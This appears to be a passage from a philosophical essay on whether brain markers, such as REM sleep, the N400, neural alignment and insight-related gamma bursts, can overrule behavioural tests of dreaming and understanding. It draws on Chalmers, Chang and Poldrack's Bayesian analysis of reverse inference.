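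Malcolm was right that Dement and Kleitman needed the reports. If they had never woken anyone, studying eye movements would have taught them nothing about dreams. But his conclusion is much stronger, and it depends on what he meant by a criterion. Dearden's thesis on Malcolm's book shows that Malcolm thought a criterion settles whether someone dreamed. On this view, if a man wakes with nothing to tell, "You have forgotten your dream" adds nothing to "You have no dream to tell."

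That is hard to accept, because a woman may say at seven o'clock that she didn't dream, then remember a dream about a flood while she is running her bath. Most people would say that she dreamed during the night and her first answer was wrong. Malcolm could reply that her second answer is the criterion, but then the first one did not settle the question. If a criterion is a ground that further facts can defeat, waking reports can be the criterion of dreaming and still sometimes be mistaken.

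Putnam replied to Malcolm in 1962 with an example much like his earlier one about polio. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* describes it, some neurologists had come to believe that a virus caused multiple sclerosis. On Malcolm's account, if doctors began to diagnose the disease by testing for the virus, they would be talking about a different disease. Putnam thought they would know more about the same one. Likewise, he thought scientists who found new ways of detecting dreams would still be talking about dreams.

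Putnam's account fits medicine better than Malcolm's does, but some new tests do change the subject. The virus would be a good test for multiple sclerosis if most confidently diagnosed patients turned out to have it and it explained their symptoms. If only half of those patients had it, along with a third of healthy people, doctors would stop using the test, because results that unreliable in clear cases would give them no reason to change their diagnoses in doubtful ones. Whether REM sleep could be used to correct a sleeper's report therefore depended partly on whether it continued to match clear reports of dreams.

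### Dreams outside REM sleep

By 1959 another group had obtained dream reports after 34 per cent of awakenings outside REM sleep. In 1962 the psychologist David Foulkes obtained them after 54 per cent, even after excluding reports that sounded more like ordinary thinking. In 21 studies that Montangero groups by date, the average rate outside REM sleep rose from 4.5 per cent in four early studies by the Chicago group and its colleagues to 38 per cent in eleven studies by other researchers in the 1960s, and then to 67 per cent in six studies published between 1979 and 1998.

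Later studies found more dreaming outside REM sleep partly because researchers changed what they counted as a dream, and presumably not because people dreamed more. Dement and Kleitman had excluded reports that they found incoherent or short of detail. The wording of the question may matter too. Siclari and colleagues, in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), woke people repeatedly during the night and, as *Fear in dreams and in wakefulness* explains, asked for the last thing that had been going through their minds before the alarm. Someone who had been seeing a vague face could answer this question, but might have said "no" if asked whether he had been dreaming.

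Defenders of the REM marker suggested that people who reported dreams after non-REM sleep were remembering them from an earlier REM period. This was reasonable, but when researchers tested it by waking people before their first REM period of the night, those people also reported dreams.

Evidence from brain damage also separated dreaming from REM sleep. Sutton describes how the neuropsychologist Mark Solms found two large groups of patients who still had normal REM sleep but said they had stopped dreaming after damage to the front or towards the back of the brain. Some of these patients may have kept dreaming but lost the ability to remember it. To find out, researchers would again need evidence of dreaming besides REM sleep.

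Waking reports first supported REM sleep as a marker of dreaming and later showed its limits. If scientists had made REM sleep the criterion of dreaming in 1957, no waking report could have counted against it. Likewise, no case can count against N once researchers use N as the criterion of understanding.

Researchers could also correct one dream report using what they had learned about memory from many others. People often forget a dream if someone switches on a bright light as they wake, or if they immediately start thinking about the day ahead. They also remember less when they wake gradually than when they wake abruptly. A researcher who knows this has a reason to doubt someone who woke slowly and reports no dream, and can wake the same person more abruptly on another night.

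A more radical doubt is that all dream reports might be misleading. Dennett imagined that nobody experiences anything while asleep, and that the brain inserts a ready-made memory at the moment of waking. People would then give exactly the same reports as they do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) describes evidence against this from lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming. They agree before sleep to move their eyes right, left, right, left when they realise they are dreaming. The signals show up on recordings made during sleep, and researchers have used them to time what people do in their dreams.

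Malcolm would have said that anyone who can send a signal is not sound asleep. But these people are asleep by the usual laboratory measures, so his answer looks more like a decision about how to use the word "asleep" than an objection to the evidence.

Siclari's team also proposed a better marker than REM. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* reported that dream reports after non-REM sleep followed a decrease in slow electrical activity and an increase in fast activity towards the back of the brain. In 2024, *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, by Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues, reported something similar in sleepwalkers. The back of the brain was more active before episodes in which they later said they had experienced something than before episodes in which they said they had experienced nothing.

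Other attempts to confirm the new marker had mixed results. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a critical commentary, reports that some later studies partly replicated the result, but one by Wong and colleagues found no significant difference between awakenings with and without a dream report. A 2025 review, *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, cites a recent conclusion that there is still no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming.

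A marker can track sleep stage well but dreaming badly. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* examines a measure of how varied the brain's electrical activity is. The measure differed between sleep stages, but when researchers compared 99 reports from people woken in one non-REM stage, they found no significant difference in it between those who had been dreaming and those who reported no experience. They could recognise this failure only because they had asked the sleepers about their experience.

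### The premise that experiments leave untested

Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, set out the reasoning behind experiments like these. Researchers have no "consciousness meter", so they must assume in advance that something they can measure shows what a person is conscious of. Chalmers called such an assumption a bridging principle. The most common one is that if someone says she sees a table, she is conscious of the table. Monkeys cannot say what they see, so researchers train them to press a bar instead.

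Chalmers suggested a principle that covers both cases. Information is conscious when a person or animal can use it directly to control many kinds of behaviour, such as speaking, pointing and pressing bars. He called this "global availability". If researchers find that a neural process, G, goes with it, they can argue as follows:

1. Someone is conscious of something when and only when the information is globally available to her.
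2. Information is globally available to her when and only when G occurs.
3. Therefore, she is conscious of something when and only when G occurs.

Experiments support the second premise. Chalmers claimed that they do not test the first, because nobody has independent access to other people's consciousness. In his view, the first premise rests on judgements about what counts as a conscious process and on what each of us knows from our own experience. He admitted that in practice scientists don't keep the two stages so separate and may refine their bridging principles as research goes on.

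He also remarked that scientists seldom state these principles. If Dement and Kleitman had written theirs down, they would have had to explain why a sleeper who reported no dream had forgotten one if woken from REM sleep but had not had one if woken from non-REM sleep.

The scanner team's bridging principle is that someone understands the series when and only when she can continue it and state the rule. If some students understand the rule but can't state it when a researcher asks, the team will wrongly count them as not understanding and look for a pattern that those students lack.

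Like Kriegel's doubts about simplicity, Chalmers's point is a bigger problem for consciousness than for understanding, because researchers can check one test of understanding against others. For example, they can see whether a student who went blank in the scanner can state the rule later in a relaxed conversation.

### How thermometers came to correct the hand

The history of thermometers suggests that scientists can begin with a principle they cannot test and still improve on it. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged how hot things were by touch. Then they noticed that air and liquids expand when they feel hotter, and built instruments in which a liquid rose or fell in a tube. These instruments, which Chang calls thermoscopes, had no numerical scale, so they could show only that one thing was hotter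 than another. Nobody would have taken the rising liquid as a sign of heat if it had usually risen when things felt colder.

Yet people came to trust thermoscopes over their hands. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope in the same water gives a single reading. Its readings match touch in most ordinary cases and are better where touch gives conflicting results, so it is reasonable to trust the thermoscope.

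Adding a numerical scale raised a problem much like the one Chalmers describes. A mercury thermometer measures temperature correctly only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check this, scientists would have had to compare the mercury's expansion with the true temperature, which they needed a thermometer to find.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress on this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air of different densities. This did not prove that the air thermometers were correct, but it gave Regnault a good reason to prefer them without knowing the true temperature.

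Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect and use it to develop a better one, which they then use to correct the first. This is consistent with the claim that a marker must be validated by something other than itself, because the readings of the first thermoscopes had to match what people felt by touch before anyone could trust them. But that does not mean touch is right whenever the two disagree.

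Researchers could therefore validate N with a written test and later use N to show that the test had misjudged someone. For that, they would need evidence that N was more consistent than the test or agreed better with other signs of understanding.

### Does the marker pick out a natural kind?

Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne recommended a related strategy for consciousness in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010). Researchers begin with people who show the usual signs of consciousness and look for other properties these people share. If many of those properties regularly occur together and one underlying mechanism explains why, consciousness may be a natural kind, a grouping that, like gold, exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. Someone might then be conscious without showing the usual signs, just as a lump of gold is still gold when it is covered in mud.

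Bayne and colleagues defended a version of this strategy in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024). They recommended extending tests gradually from familiar cases to less familiar ones, and revising the tests as they go. Like Chang's scientists, researchers could start without having proved their first bridging principle.

The strategy can go wrong if the original examples do not belong to a single kind. People used the word "jade" for centuries before mineralogists found that it covers two different minerals. *Natural Kinds of Sleep Experience* argues that the word "dream" may likewise cover different kinds of experience. Reports from REM sleep tend to be vivid and emotional, while reports from other stages are often more like ordinary thoughts. If these are two kinds of experience, REM sleep might still be a good marker of one, but it would be a mistake to look for brain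 activity common to every report, just as it would be to look for a single chemical formula for jade.

Montangero gives a reason to doubt that there are two kinds. Longer reports contain more of the features people associate with dreams, and reports from REM sleep tend to be longer. When researchers compare reports of the same length, most of the differences disappear. He suggests that people may simply remember more of their experiences when they wake from REM sleep. *Natural Kinds of Sleep Experience* recommends treating the unity of dreaming as a hypothesis to test, and does not claim that there are definitely two kinds. That recommendation seems right on the present evidence.

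Researchers should treat the unity of understanding in the same way, since people who use the formula and people who look at the gaps may have different brain structures. The strategy would then need a separate marker for each group.

### Is an ability like a temperature?

The temperature of a bath is a different thing from how it feels. Hot water also melts butter, cooks eggs and makes mercury expand, so once physicists had studied these other effects, they could rely very little on touch. If everyone's skin went numb tomorrow, baths would be as hot as before and thermometers would work just as well.

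Correct answers seem more closely connected to understanding than sensations are to heat. If understanding a series is an ability, a person who continues the series is exercising that ability, and the numbers she writes are not just an effect of her understanding.

Suppose researchers find a pattern in the brain of every swimmer they examine. They then meet a man who has the pattern but sinks as soon as he gets into the pool. Perhaps he has cramp, or is frightened by the depth. If he swims in the shallow end the next day, the marker was right and the first test was wrong. But suppose he keeps sinking for years, in every pool, even when he is healthy, calm and trying to swim. At some point it would be absurd to take the pattern as proof that he can swim.

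The case is even clearer for a woman who lacks the pattern but swims twenty lengths, since no scan could show that she can't swim. Correct answers are less conclusive than swimming, because a student may have copied them. But if the student also does well on a new series by herself, the absence of the marker gives us reason to doubt the marker rather than her understanding.

We can therefore use a marker to overrule a failed test more easily than a passed one. Many things can stop a person from using an ability she has, but people rarely keep doing something well, in varied conditions and without help, if they lack the ability. Temperature has no such asymmetry, since we can use a thermometer to correct someone who thinks the bath is hot as easily as someone who thinks it is cold.

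A follower of Lewis might object that this makes too much of the word "ability". But Lewis's view and the view that understanding is an ability have the same implications in many cases. On both views, a swimmer with both arms in plaster has not forgotten how to swim, and a paralysed mathematician may still understand algebra. The views differ only about someone who has the usual brain state but cannot answer, even though nothing prevents him from answering. On Lewis's view he may still understand, because a state can occur without its usual effects, whereas he does not understand if understanding is an ability.

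Such cases may be rare, and a marker of an ability can be useful even if they occur. Hospitals test newborns' hearing by playing clicks and recording the faint sounds that a healthy inner ear gives off in response. Babies cannot say what they hear, but the method can be checked on older people with the same kind of ear, many of whom can. It still misses some babies who have trouble hearing because the nerve does not carry the signal properly to the brain, although their ears respond normally. Doctors do not conclude from the ear's response that such a child can hear after all.

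### When the better marker agrees less with the test

Researchers may reject a good marker because they compared it with a poor test. Suppose 200 people take a written test on B's series. Half of them understand the series, but the researchers don't know which half. The test gives the right result for 90 people in each half. Ten people who understand fail because they panic, and ten who do not understand pass because they can see a neighbour's answers.

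The researchers have two candidate markers. One occurs in everyone who understands and in nobody else. The other matches the test's results even when they are wrong, perhaps because it is a marker of confidence, which is high in people who understand and stay calm, and also in people who can see the answers.

| Group | Written test | Perfect marker | Copying marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 who understand and stay calm | Pass | Present | Present |
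| 10 who understand but panic | Fail | Present | Absent |
| 10 who do not understand but copy | Pass | Absent | Present |
| 90 who do not understand or copy | Fail | Absent | Absent |

The researchers use the written test as the reference standard, meaning that they take its results as correct when they evaluate a new marker. The perfect marker agrees with the test in 90 + 90 = 180 of the 200 cases, while the copying marker agrees with it in all of them. The researchers will therefore report that the perfect marker is 90 per cent accurate and the copying marker 100 per cent accurate, although the copying marker is in fact wrong about twenty people.

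High agreement may therefore mean only that a marker and a test make the same mistakes. A third marker might also classify 90 per cent of each half correctly, but make its mistakes independently of the test's. The marker and the test would both be right in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree on about 82 per cent, or 164 people. This marker is as accurate as the copying marker but agrees with the test on 36 fewer people.

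Since the test is wrong about twenty people, any marker that agrees with it in more than 180 cases must share some of its mistakes. If the researchers knew how often the test was wrong, they would be right to suspect a marker that agreed with it in all 200 cases. But they cannot find out how often the test is wrong from the test itself.

The researchers can start with the 20 people about whom the two markers disagree, the ten who panicked and the ten who copied. They could see each person alone, allow plenty of time, and ask them to continue a new series and explain it aloud. Suppose this second test also classifies 90 per cent of people correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. About nine of the ten who panicked will pass, and about nine of the ten who copied will fail. The second test will therefore agree with the perfect marker on about 18 of the 20 people and with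 the copying marker on about two. If the copying marker were the accurate one, the researchers would expect the opposite result.

This works only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. If the researchers give another written test in the same crowded room, the people who panicked or copied before may do the same, and the copying marker will look perfect again. To choose a useful second test, the researchers need to know something about why people pass or fail tests when they shouldn't. Teachers know a good deal about this without measuring brain activity.

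The researchers could also try to separate the markers by changing one thing at a time. They could falsely tell some of the people who understand that they did badly on the first paper. If the copying marker is a marker of confidence, it should fade in these people even though they can still continue the series. The researchers could then teach the ten who copied until they can continue new series by themselves. The perfect marker should appear as they learn, whereas the copying marker was there before the lessons. Chalmers recommends a similar approach to find out whether a brain process is a mechanism of global availability or merely accompanies it.

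After enough of these checks, the researchers might reasonably trust the perfect marker more than the written test. If a new student failed the test but showed the marker, and went home before anyone could question her, the researchers would have good grounds for saying that she probably understands the series. Their grounds would be weaker if she had learned the series by a method that none of the 200 had used, or if an injury had changed how her brain works, because they would not yet have checked the marker in anyone like her.

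## Brain signals used as signs of comprehension and insight

Real brain signals correlate with comprehension much less reliably than N, the hypothetical process that occurs in everyone who understands a series and in nobody else. The N400, one of the best known, is a negative shift in the EEG that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word that doesn't fit what came before it.

Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, discovered the N400 by showing people 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. In one experiment, a random quarter of the sentences ended with a moderately odd word, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall". In another, the odd words were stranger, as in "He took a sip from the transmitter". The response to a single word is hard to distinguish from the brain's other electrical activity, so Kutas and Hillyard averaged the recordings across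 many sentences. The average voltage began to turn negative about 250 milliseconds after an odd word appeared and peaked at about 400. The effect was larger for the stranger words, and all 12 people who read them showed it.

Surprise alone does not explain the N400. In a third experiment, every sentence made sense, but a quarter of them ended with a word in larger letters. These words produced a late positive wave but no N400.

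Kutas and Hillyard assumed that healthy adults could understand "He took a sip from" and did not test whether each reader had understood each sentence. That assumption is a reasonable bridging principle for such simple sentences. They told people to expect questions about the sentences at the end, and they used ratings to classify the last words. On a scale from 1 (expected) to 7 (totally unexpected), ordinary endings averaged 1.39, moderately odd endings 6.28 and the stranger endings 6.96.

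If a woman's N400 is larger for "He spread the warm bread with socks" than for the same sentence ending in "butter", she very probably knows something about what these words mean, because someone who knew no English would have no reason to respond differently to the two endings. It is less clear what else the N400 shows. Kutas and Hillyard wrote that they could not yet be certain which part of a person's reaction it reflected, and suggested it might be a "second look" at a sentence that made no sense. In *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, Kutas and Hillyard (1983) later found that grammatical errors in a passage produced smaller and less consistent responses than words with the wrong meaning. A reader can therefore notice that something is wrong with a sentence without producing a large N400.

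### Sparrows, vehicles and javelins

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, separated the N400 from comprehension more neatly. They showed people sentences such as "A sparrow is a vehicle" and "A sparrow is not a vehicle", and asked them to press a button to say whether each was true. Adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves the relation between "sparrow" and "vehicle" unchanged.

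| Sentence | Truth | Are the two nouns closely related? | Voltage about 250 to 450 ms after the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | True | Yes | Less negative |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | False | No | More negative |
| A sparrow is not a bird | False | Yes | Less negative |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | True | No | More negative |

The voltage depended on whether the nouns matched, not on whether the sentence was true. Suppose a researcher had seen only the first two rows and concluded that a large N400 shows that a reader has found a sentence false. She would be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negative one, so if she tested equal numbers of both, she would do no better than chance.

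Fischler and colleagues knew from the button presses how people had interpreted each sentence. Without them, they could have read the same recordings as evidence that people overlook the word "not". They proposed instead that a reader first grasps the idea that a sparrow is a vehicle and only then denies it. On this account, the negative voltage reflects an early stage of comprehension, before the reader has understood the whole sentence.

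Other studies support this for some sentences. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, people read a sentence saying that something, such as a ghost, was or was not there, and then saw a picture. When the picture came a quarter of a second later, the N400 was smaller if the picture showed the thing mentioned than if it showed something else, even when the sentence had denied that the thing was there. But *Informative Use of Negation* lists several studies in which negation did affect the N400, when the context gave the writer a reason to use it. People rarely have reason to say that a sparrow is not a vehicle, whereas a parent may well tell a child that a whale is not a fish. Fischler's result therefore doesn't show that negation never affects the N400.

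Word order can produce a similar result without any negation. Sentences like "The javelin threw the athlete" swap the thing that acts and the thing acted on. Readers immediately call such sentences absurd when asked about them, yet researchers have repeatedly found that the N400 hardly changes when the roles are reversed. They often find a larger positive wave at around 600 milliseconds instead. Javelins, throwing and athletes are associated with each other in any order, so the N400 may be much the same in a reader who has worked out who threw what and in one who has noticed only that the sentence is about sport.

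The most plausible explanation is that the N400 reflects how much work a reader has to do to retrieve a word's meaning from memory. After "He spread the warm bread with", the meaning of "butter" is easy to retrieve and the meaning of "socks" is hard. "Sparrow" makes "bird" easier, with or without "not", and "javelin" makes "threw" easier whether the athlete comes before or after the verb. A rival view is that the N400 reflects how much a word changes the reader's idea of what the sentence describes. This view can also explain the javelin result, if readers begin by assuming that the athlete did the throwing. Researchers have not settled the matter, but on both views a small N400 shows only that a word came easily. The words of a hymn may come easily to someone who has sung it every Sunday since childhood and never asked what it means.

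### Students whose brains respond alike

Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2021), in *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, followed 20 students through an introductory computer science course at Princeton. The students watched 197 minutes of the lecture videos in an fMRI scanner and also took the final exam there. For each half-minute of video, the researchers compared the pattern of activity in a region of one student's brain with the average pattern in the other students, and called the similarity "alignment".

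The course staff decided who had understood the course by marking each student's spoken answers to 16 questions on programming and theory. All the students had scored zero on the same exam before the course, and at the end they scored between 22 and 76 out of 100.

Students whose brains responded more like everyone else's tended to score higher on the exam. The correlation between this alignment and exam score was 0.75 in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and 0.62 in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain. At 0.75, differences in alignment could account for about 56 per cent of the variation in scores (0.75² ≈ 0.56). But this was the highest correlation among eight regions, in only 20 students, so the true figure may well be lower.

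Meshulam and colleagues also unexpectedly found correlations of 0.46 and 0.41 in the brain areas that first process sound and sight. They suggest that stronger students may have attended to details of the videos that others missed. Some of the alignment may therefore have come from watching the screen, which a student can do without following the lecture. The videos alone also cannot explain the exam scores, since the students saw only about a seventh of the course's lecture segments in the scanner and did much of their learning elsewhere. Conscientious students may watch closely and also study hard at home, so alignment could predict their scores without being a sign that they understood the lecture.

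To deal with this problem, the researchers compared each student's good exam answers with the same student's bad ones, so that the student's general conscientiousness was the same on both sides of the comparison. Students still tended to score higher on questions where their brain activity was more like that of the class, or like that of graduate students recruited as experts, but the correlations were much weaker. In the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, they were 0.28 for alignment with the class and 0.23 with the experts. In the hippocampus, which had predicted the final score best, the correlation was 0.16 for the class and close to zero for the experts.

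Even these correlations may partly reflect what the students were saying. Two students who correctly explain how a linked list works will use many of the same words, while a third who doesn't understand it will say something else. The researchers allowed for the length of the answers, but answers of the same length can still differ greatly in content.

Alignment also depends on what the rest of the class thinks. If most pupils in a class had learned to continue the "+2" series after 1000 by writing 1004, like the pupil in §185 of the *Investigations*, the one pupil who wrote 1002 might be the least aligned with the others. Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that a class may share misunderstandings, and point out that its members would then resemble each other but not the experts. This is a good reason to scan experts, but researchers must first decide who the experts are, and they would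 not use brain activity to do so.

Meshulam and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cetron and colleagues that tried to read students' understanding more directly from brain scans. Engineering students and novices looked at photographs of real structures and thought about the forces acting on them. Experts had labeled each structure as a cantilever, a truss or a vertical load, and the researchers trained a program to identify these categories from the scans. The researchers could detect differences in how well individuals understood the physics.

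If such a program outputs "cantilever" when the photograph shows a truss, it may have misread the student's brain activity, or it may have correctly detected that the student mistook the truss for a cantilever. Both cases count as errors when the program is scored against the experts' labels. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask the student what he thought the structure was.

### The feeling of a solution

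B's "Now I can go on!" came suddenly, and psychologists have studied what happens in the brain at such moments. In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004) gave people three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and up to 30 seconds to find a fourth that goes with all of them. The answer here is "apple", which makes "pineapple", "crab apple" and "apple sauce".

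People pressed buttons as soon as they had a solution, said it aloud, and then reported whether it had come with a feeling of insight. The experimenters had described this feeling as an "Aha!" in which the answer comes all at once and seems obviously right. In the fMRI experiment, people solved 59 per cent of the problems and reported insight for 56 per cent of their solutions.

Jung-Beeman and colleagues found that an area in the right temporal lobe, above the ear, was more active when people solved a problem with insight than when they solved one without it. They also recorded EEG from a separate group of 19 people doing the same task. When these people solved a problem with insight, a burst of fast activity, called gamma activity, occurred over roughly the same area about 0.3 seconds before they pressed the buttons. The burst did not occur when they solved a problem without insight. Jung-Beeman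 and colleagues inferred that it reflects the moment when a solution suddenly becomes conscious.

The burst looks like a promising marker of B's sudden understanding, but the researchers compared correct solutions only with other correct solutions. A woman who tries "tree", then "cake", then "apple", and checks that "apple" fits all three words, knows the answer as well as a man to whom "apple" came in a flash, but only he shows the burst. So the burst can't be necessary for knowing the answer, and at most it distinguishes one way of reaching the answer from another. The experiment also doesn't show whether the burst occurs when someone suddenly arrives at a wrong answer.

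Later researchers have not always found the burst in the same place. *Deconstructing Insight* reports an experiment with similar word problems in which people rated how suddenly each solution had come, on a four-point scale. Solutions rated most sudden produced more gamma activity than those rated least sudden, but towards the back of the head. The paper suggests that the location differed partly because participants were asked about suddenness, whereas Jung-Beeman and colleagues had asked about the "Aha!" feeling. If so, a small change in how people sort their own solutions can change which signal appears to be the marker.

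Stimulating the right temporal lobe might show whether it helps to produce insights or is merely active when they occur. Results so far are mixed. *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper about moments of insight, cites a study in which gamma-frequency stimulation of this area increased the number of verbal problems that people solved with insight. In *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, a different kind of stimulation had no significant effect on verbal insight. Even when stimulation increases reports of insight, it might be helping people to find the answer, or it might be making them more inclined to say "Aha!" about answers they would have found anyway. Researchers could distinguish these effects only by counting correct answers as well as reports of insight.

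### Wrong answers that feel right

People can also have the "Aha!" feeling about a wrong answer. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such false insights. They asked 150 students to memorise lists of ten related words, one of which included "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". The students then solved four anagrams. One was "endanger", scrambled to look as much as possible like "gardener". The two words share all but one letter.

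Students reported an "Aha!" with a wrong answer on 37 per cent of these misleading anagrams, but on only 7 to 9 per cent of the other three kinds. In a second experiment, with 150 people online, the rate for misleading anagrams was 24 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent when the letters did not resemble the tempting word, and 7 per cent when the letters resembled it but the list of words was unrelated.

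False insights felt only slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who had both kinds rated false insights 5.81 on average and correct ones 6.12 in the first experiment, and 5.43 and 6.06 in the second. A student who saw "gardener" in the letters could discover her mistake by counting the Rs, but not by examining her feeling more closely.

A feeling of insight about one thing can even affect how people judge another. Grimmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Laukkonen and others in which people read statements that contained an anagram. If solving the anagram gave them an "Aha!" moment, they were more likely to judge the statement true, although the anagram had no bearing on its truth.

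The feeling is still some evidence, since several studies have found that solutions that come with an "Aha!" are more often correct than those that don't. Grimmer and colleagues think the feeling works as a rule of thumb that depends on what a person already knows, so it misleads people when their earlier knowledge or the context is misleading. They also mention the mathematician Yitang Zhang, who said he knew immediately that an idea about prime numbers would work. He was right, but he took months to produce the proof that other mathematicians needed.

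In Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, people had false insights while in the scanner. The researchers showed 31 people 120 photographs of things such as a snail or a doorknob, reduced to black and white patches that are hard to recognise. People pressed a button when they thought they recognised the object, then rated from 1 to 4 how sudden the solution was, how good it felt and how certain they were of it. The sum of the three ratings was their insight score.

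People couldn't type inside the scanner, so the researchers checked whether they were right by asking them to choose the object's category from four options. This test was crude, because someone who took the picture of a dog for a cat could choose "mammal" and count as correct. To allow for this, the researchers used a separate experiment to estimate that about 19 per cent of the answers might have been wrongly classified as correct.

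High insight scores accompanied 65.3 per cent of the correct identifications and 40.5 per cent of the incorrect ones. Brain scans showed that when insight was high, the pattern of activity in two visual areas changed more between the first sight of the picture and the solution. The amygdala and the front of the hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, were also more active. When the researchers separated the three ratings, certainty explained most of this increase in activity, and in the hippocampus it was the only rating that made an independent difference.

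The activity in the amygdala and hippocampus therefore likely tracks the feeling of having understood at least as much as the understanding itself. The change in the visual areas is a better candidate for a marker of understanding, because it concerns what people saw in the picture. Becker and colleagues compared the similarities between brain patterns for different objects with the similarities between the same objects in two computer models. The brain patterns fitted the models better after the solution than before it, and the improvement was greater when insight was high.

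But Becker and colleagues left wrong answers out of these brain analyses, as Jung-Beeman and colleagues had done. This was reasonable, because wrong answers differ from right ones in difficulty as well as in how they feel, though it means that neither study shows what happens in the brain during a false insight. Suppose a man suddenly sees a snail in the picture of the doorknob and is quite sure of it. If his hippocampus responds as it does when he is right, its activity is a marker of certainty. Activity in his visual areas may also change just as much and come to resemble the pattern for snails. A researcher could then perhaps tell from the scan that he saw a snail, but would need the original photograph to tell that he was wrong.

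### From activity back to the mind

Using any of these signals to find out what someone understands requires inferring a mental process from brain activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of it. Researchers would find that a task activated a certain area, recall that other studies had found the same area active during some mental process, and conclude that their task involved that process. For example, one group scanned rats and found that the striatum, an area linked with reward, was more active when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

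This reasoning is invalid as a deduction, because other processes may activate the same area. It would be valid if the area were active when and only when the process occurred, which is how N was related to understanding. Real brain areas are not so selective, so Poldrack asked how much an active area should change our confidence that a process is taking place. He used Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If L stands for a task's involving language and A for activity in a certain area, then

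P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)].

P(L) is the prior, the probability of L before anyone looks at the scan. P(A | L) is the probability that the area is active if the task involves language, and P(A | not L) is the probability that it is active if the task does not.

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a region in the left front of the brain that researchers have long associated with language. He searched a database of 3,222 comparisons, each of brain activity in two experimental conditions, and counted how many showed activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide in this area.

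| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166/869, or 19.1 per cent, of the language comparisons and in 199/2,353, or 8.5 per cent, of the others. Suppose that before seeing the scan we think it equally likely that a new task does or does not involve language. Then

P(L | A) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

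Activity in Broca's area raises the probability that a task engages language from 50 to 69 per cent. The strength of this evidence is measured by the Bayes factor, which is the odds after seeing the activity divided by the odds before, here about 2.3. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate and one above 10 is strong. Poldrack got a factor of 4.5 with a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 with one 40 millimetres wide, so activity in the smaller region was stronger evidence.

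The prior also matters, because only 27 per cent of the comparisons in the database concerned language. If a randomly chosen comparison shows activity in the area, the probability that it concerned language is 166/365, or 45 per cent, which is still less than half.

### Where the numbers come from

To fill in the formula, somebody must already have sorted the experiments without looking at Broca's area. P(A | L) is a proportion of the language comparisons and P(A | not L) is a proportion of the others, and the database classified the comparisons by what the experiments were about. The prior is also a judgement about the task. Poldrack notes that it will be higher if the experimenter has deliberately varied the process, and that evidence from behaviour can raise it. Only P(A), the formula's denominator, can be calculated without sorting. It is the proportion of all comparisons in which the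 area was active, 365/3,222 or 11 per cent, and by itself it gives no information about language.

The same scans would give a different result if the comparisons were labeled differently. Suppose that in 100 of the 199 other comparisons that activated the area, people had been silently naming the objects they saw, and that nobody did this in the rest. If these 100 were labeled as language, the area would have been active in 266 of 969 language comparisons and only 99 of 2,253 others. The Bayes factor would rise from 2.3 to about 6.2, which is moderate evidence instead of weak. This would be another case of an imperfect reference standard making a marker look worse than it is. But researchers can't tell from the scans that people were naming objects unless someone has already found a marker of silent naming by some other means.

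Poldrack thought that the labels in such databases were too coarse, and that psychologists needed a much more detailed list of mental processes. For example, "language" covers both reading a word aloud and following an argument. A database with a label for "understands the rule of the series" would be more useful to the scanner team, but someone would have to decide which experiments and which participants should get that label.

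To infer from a gamma burst that someone has found the right answer, a researcher needs to know how often the burst occurs with right answers and how often with wrong ones. In their insight experiments, Jung-Beeman and colleagues analysed only right answers, so they provide no figure for wrong ones.

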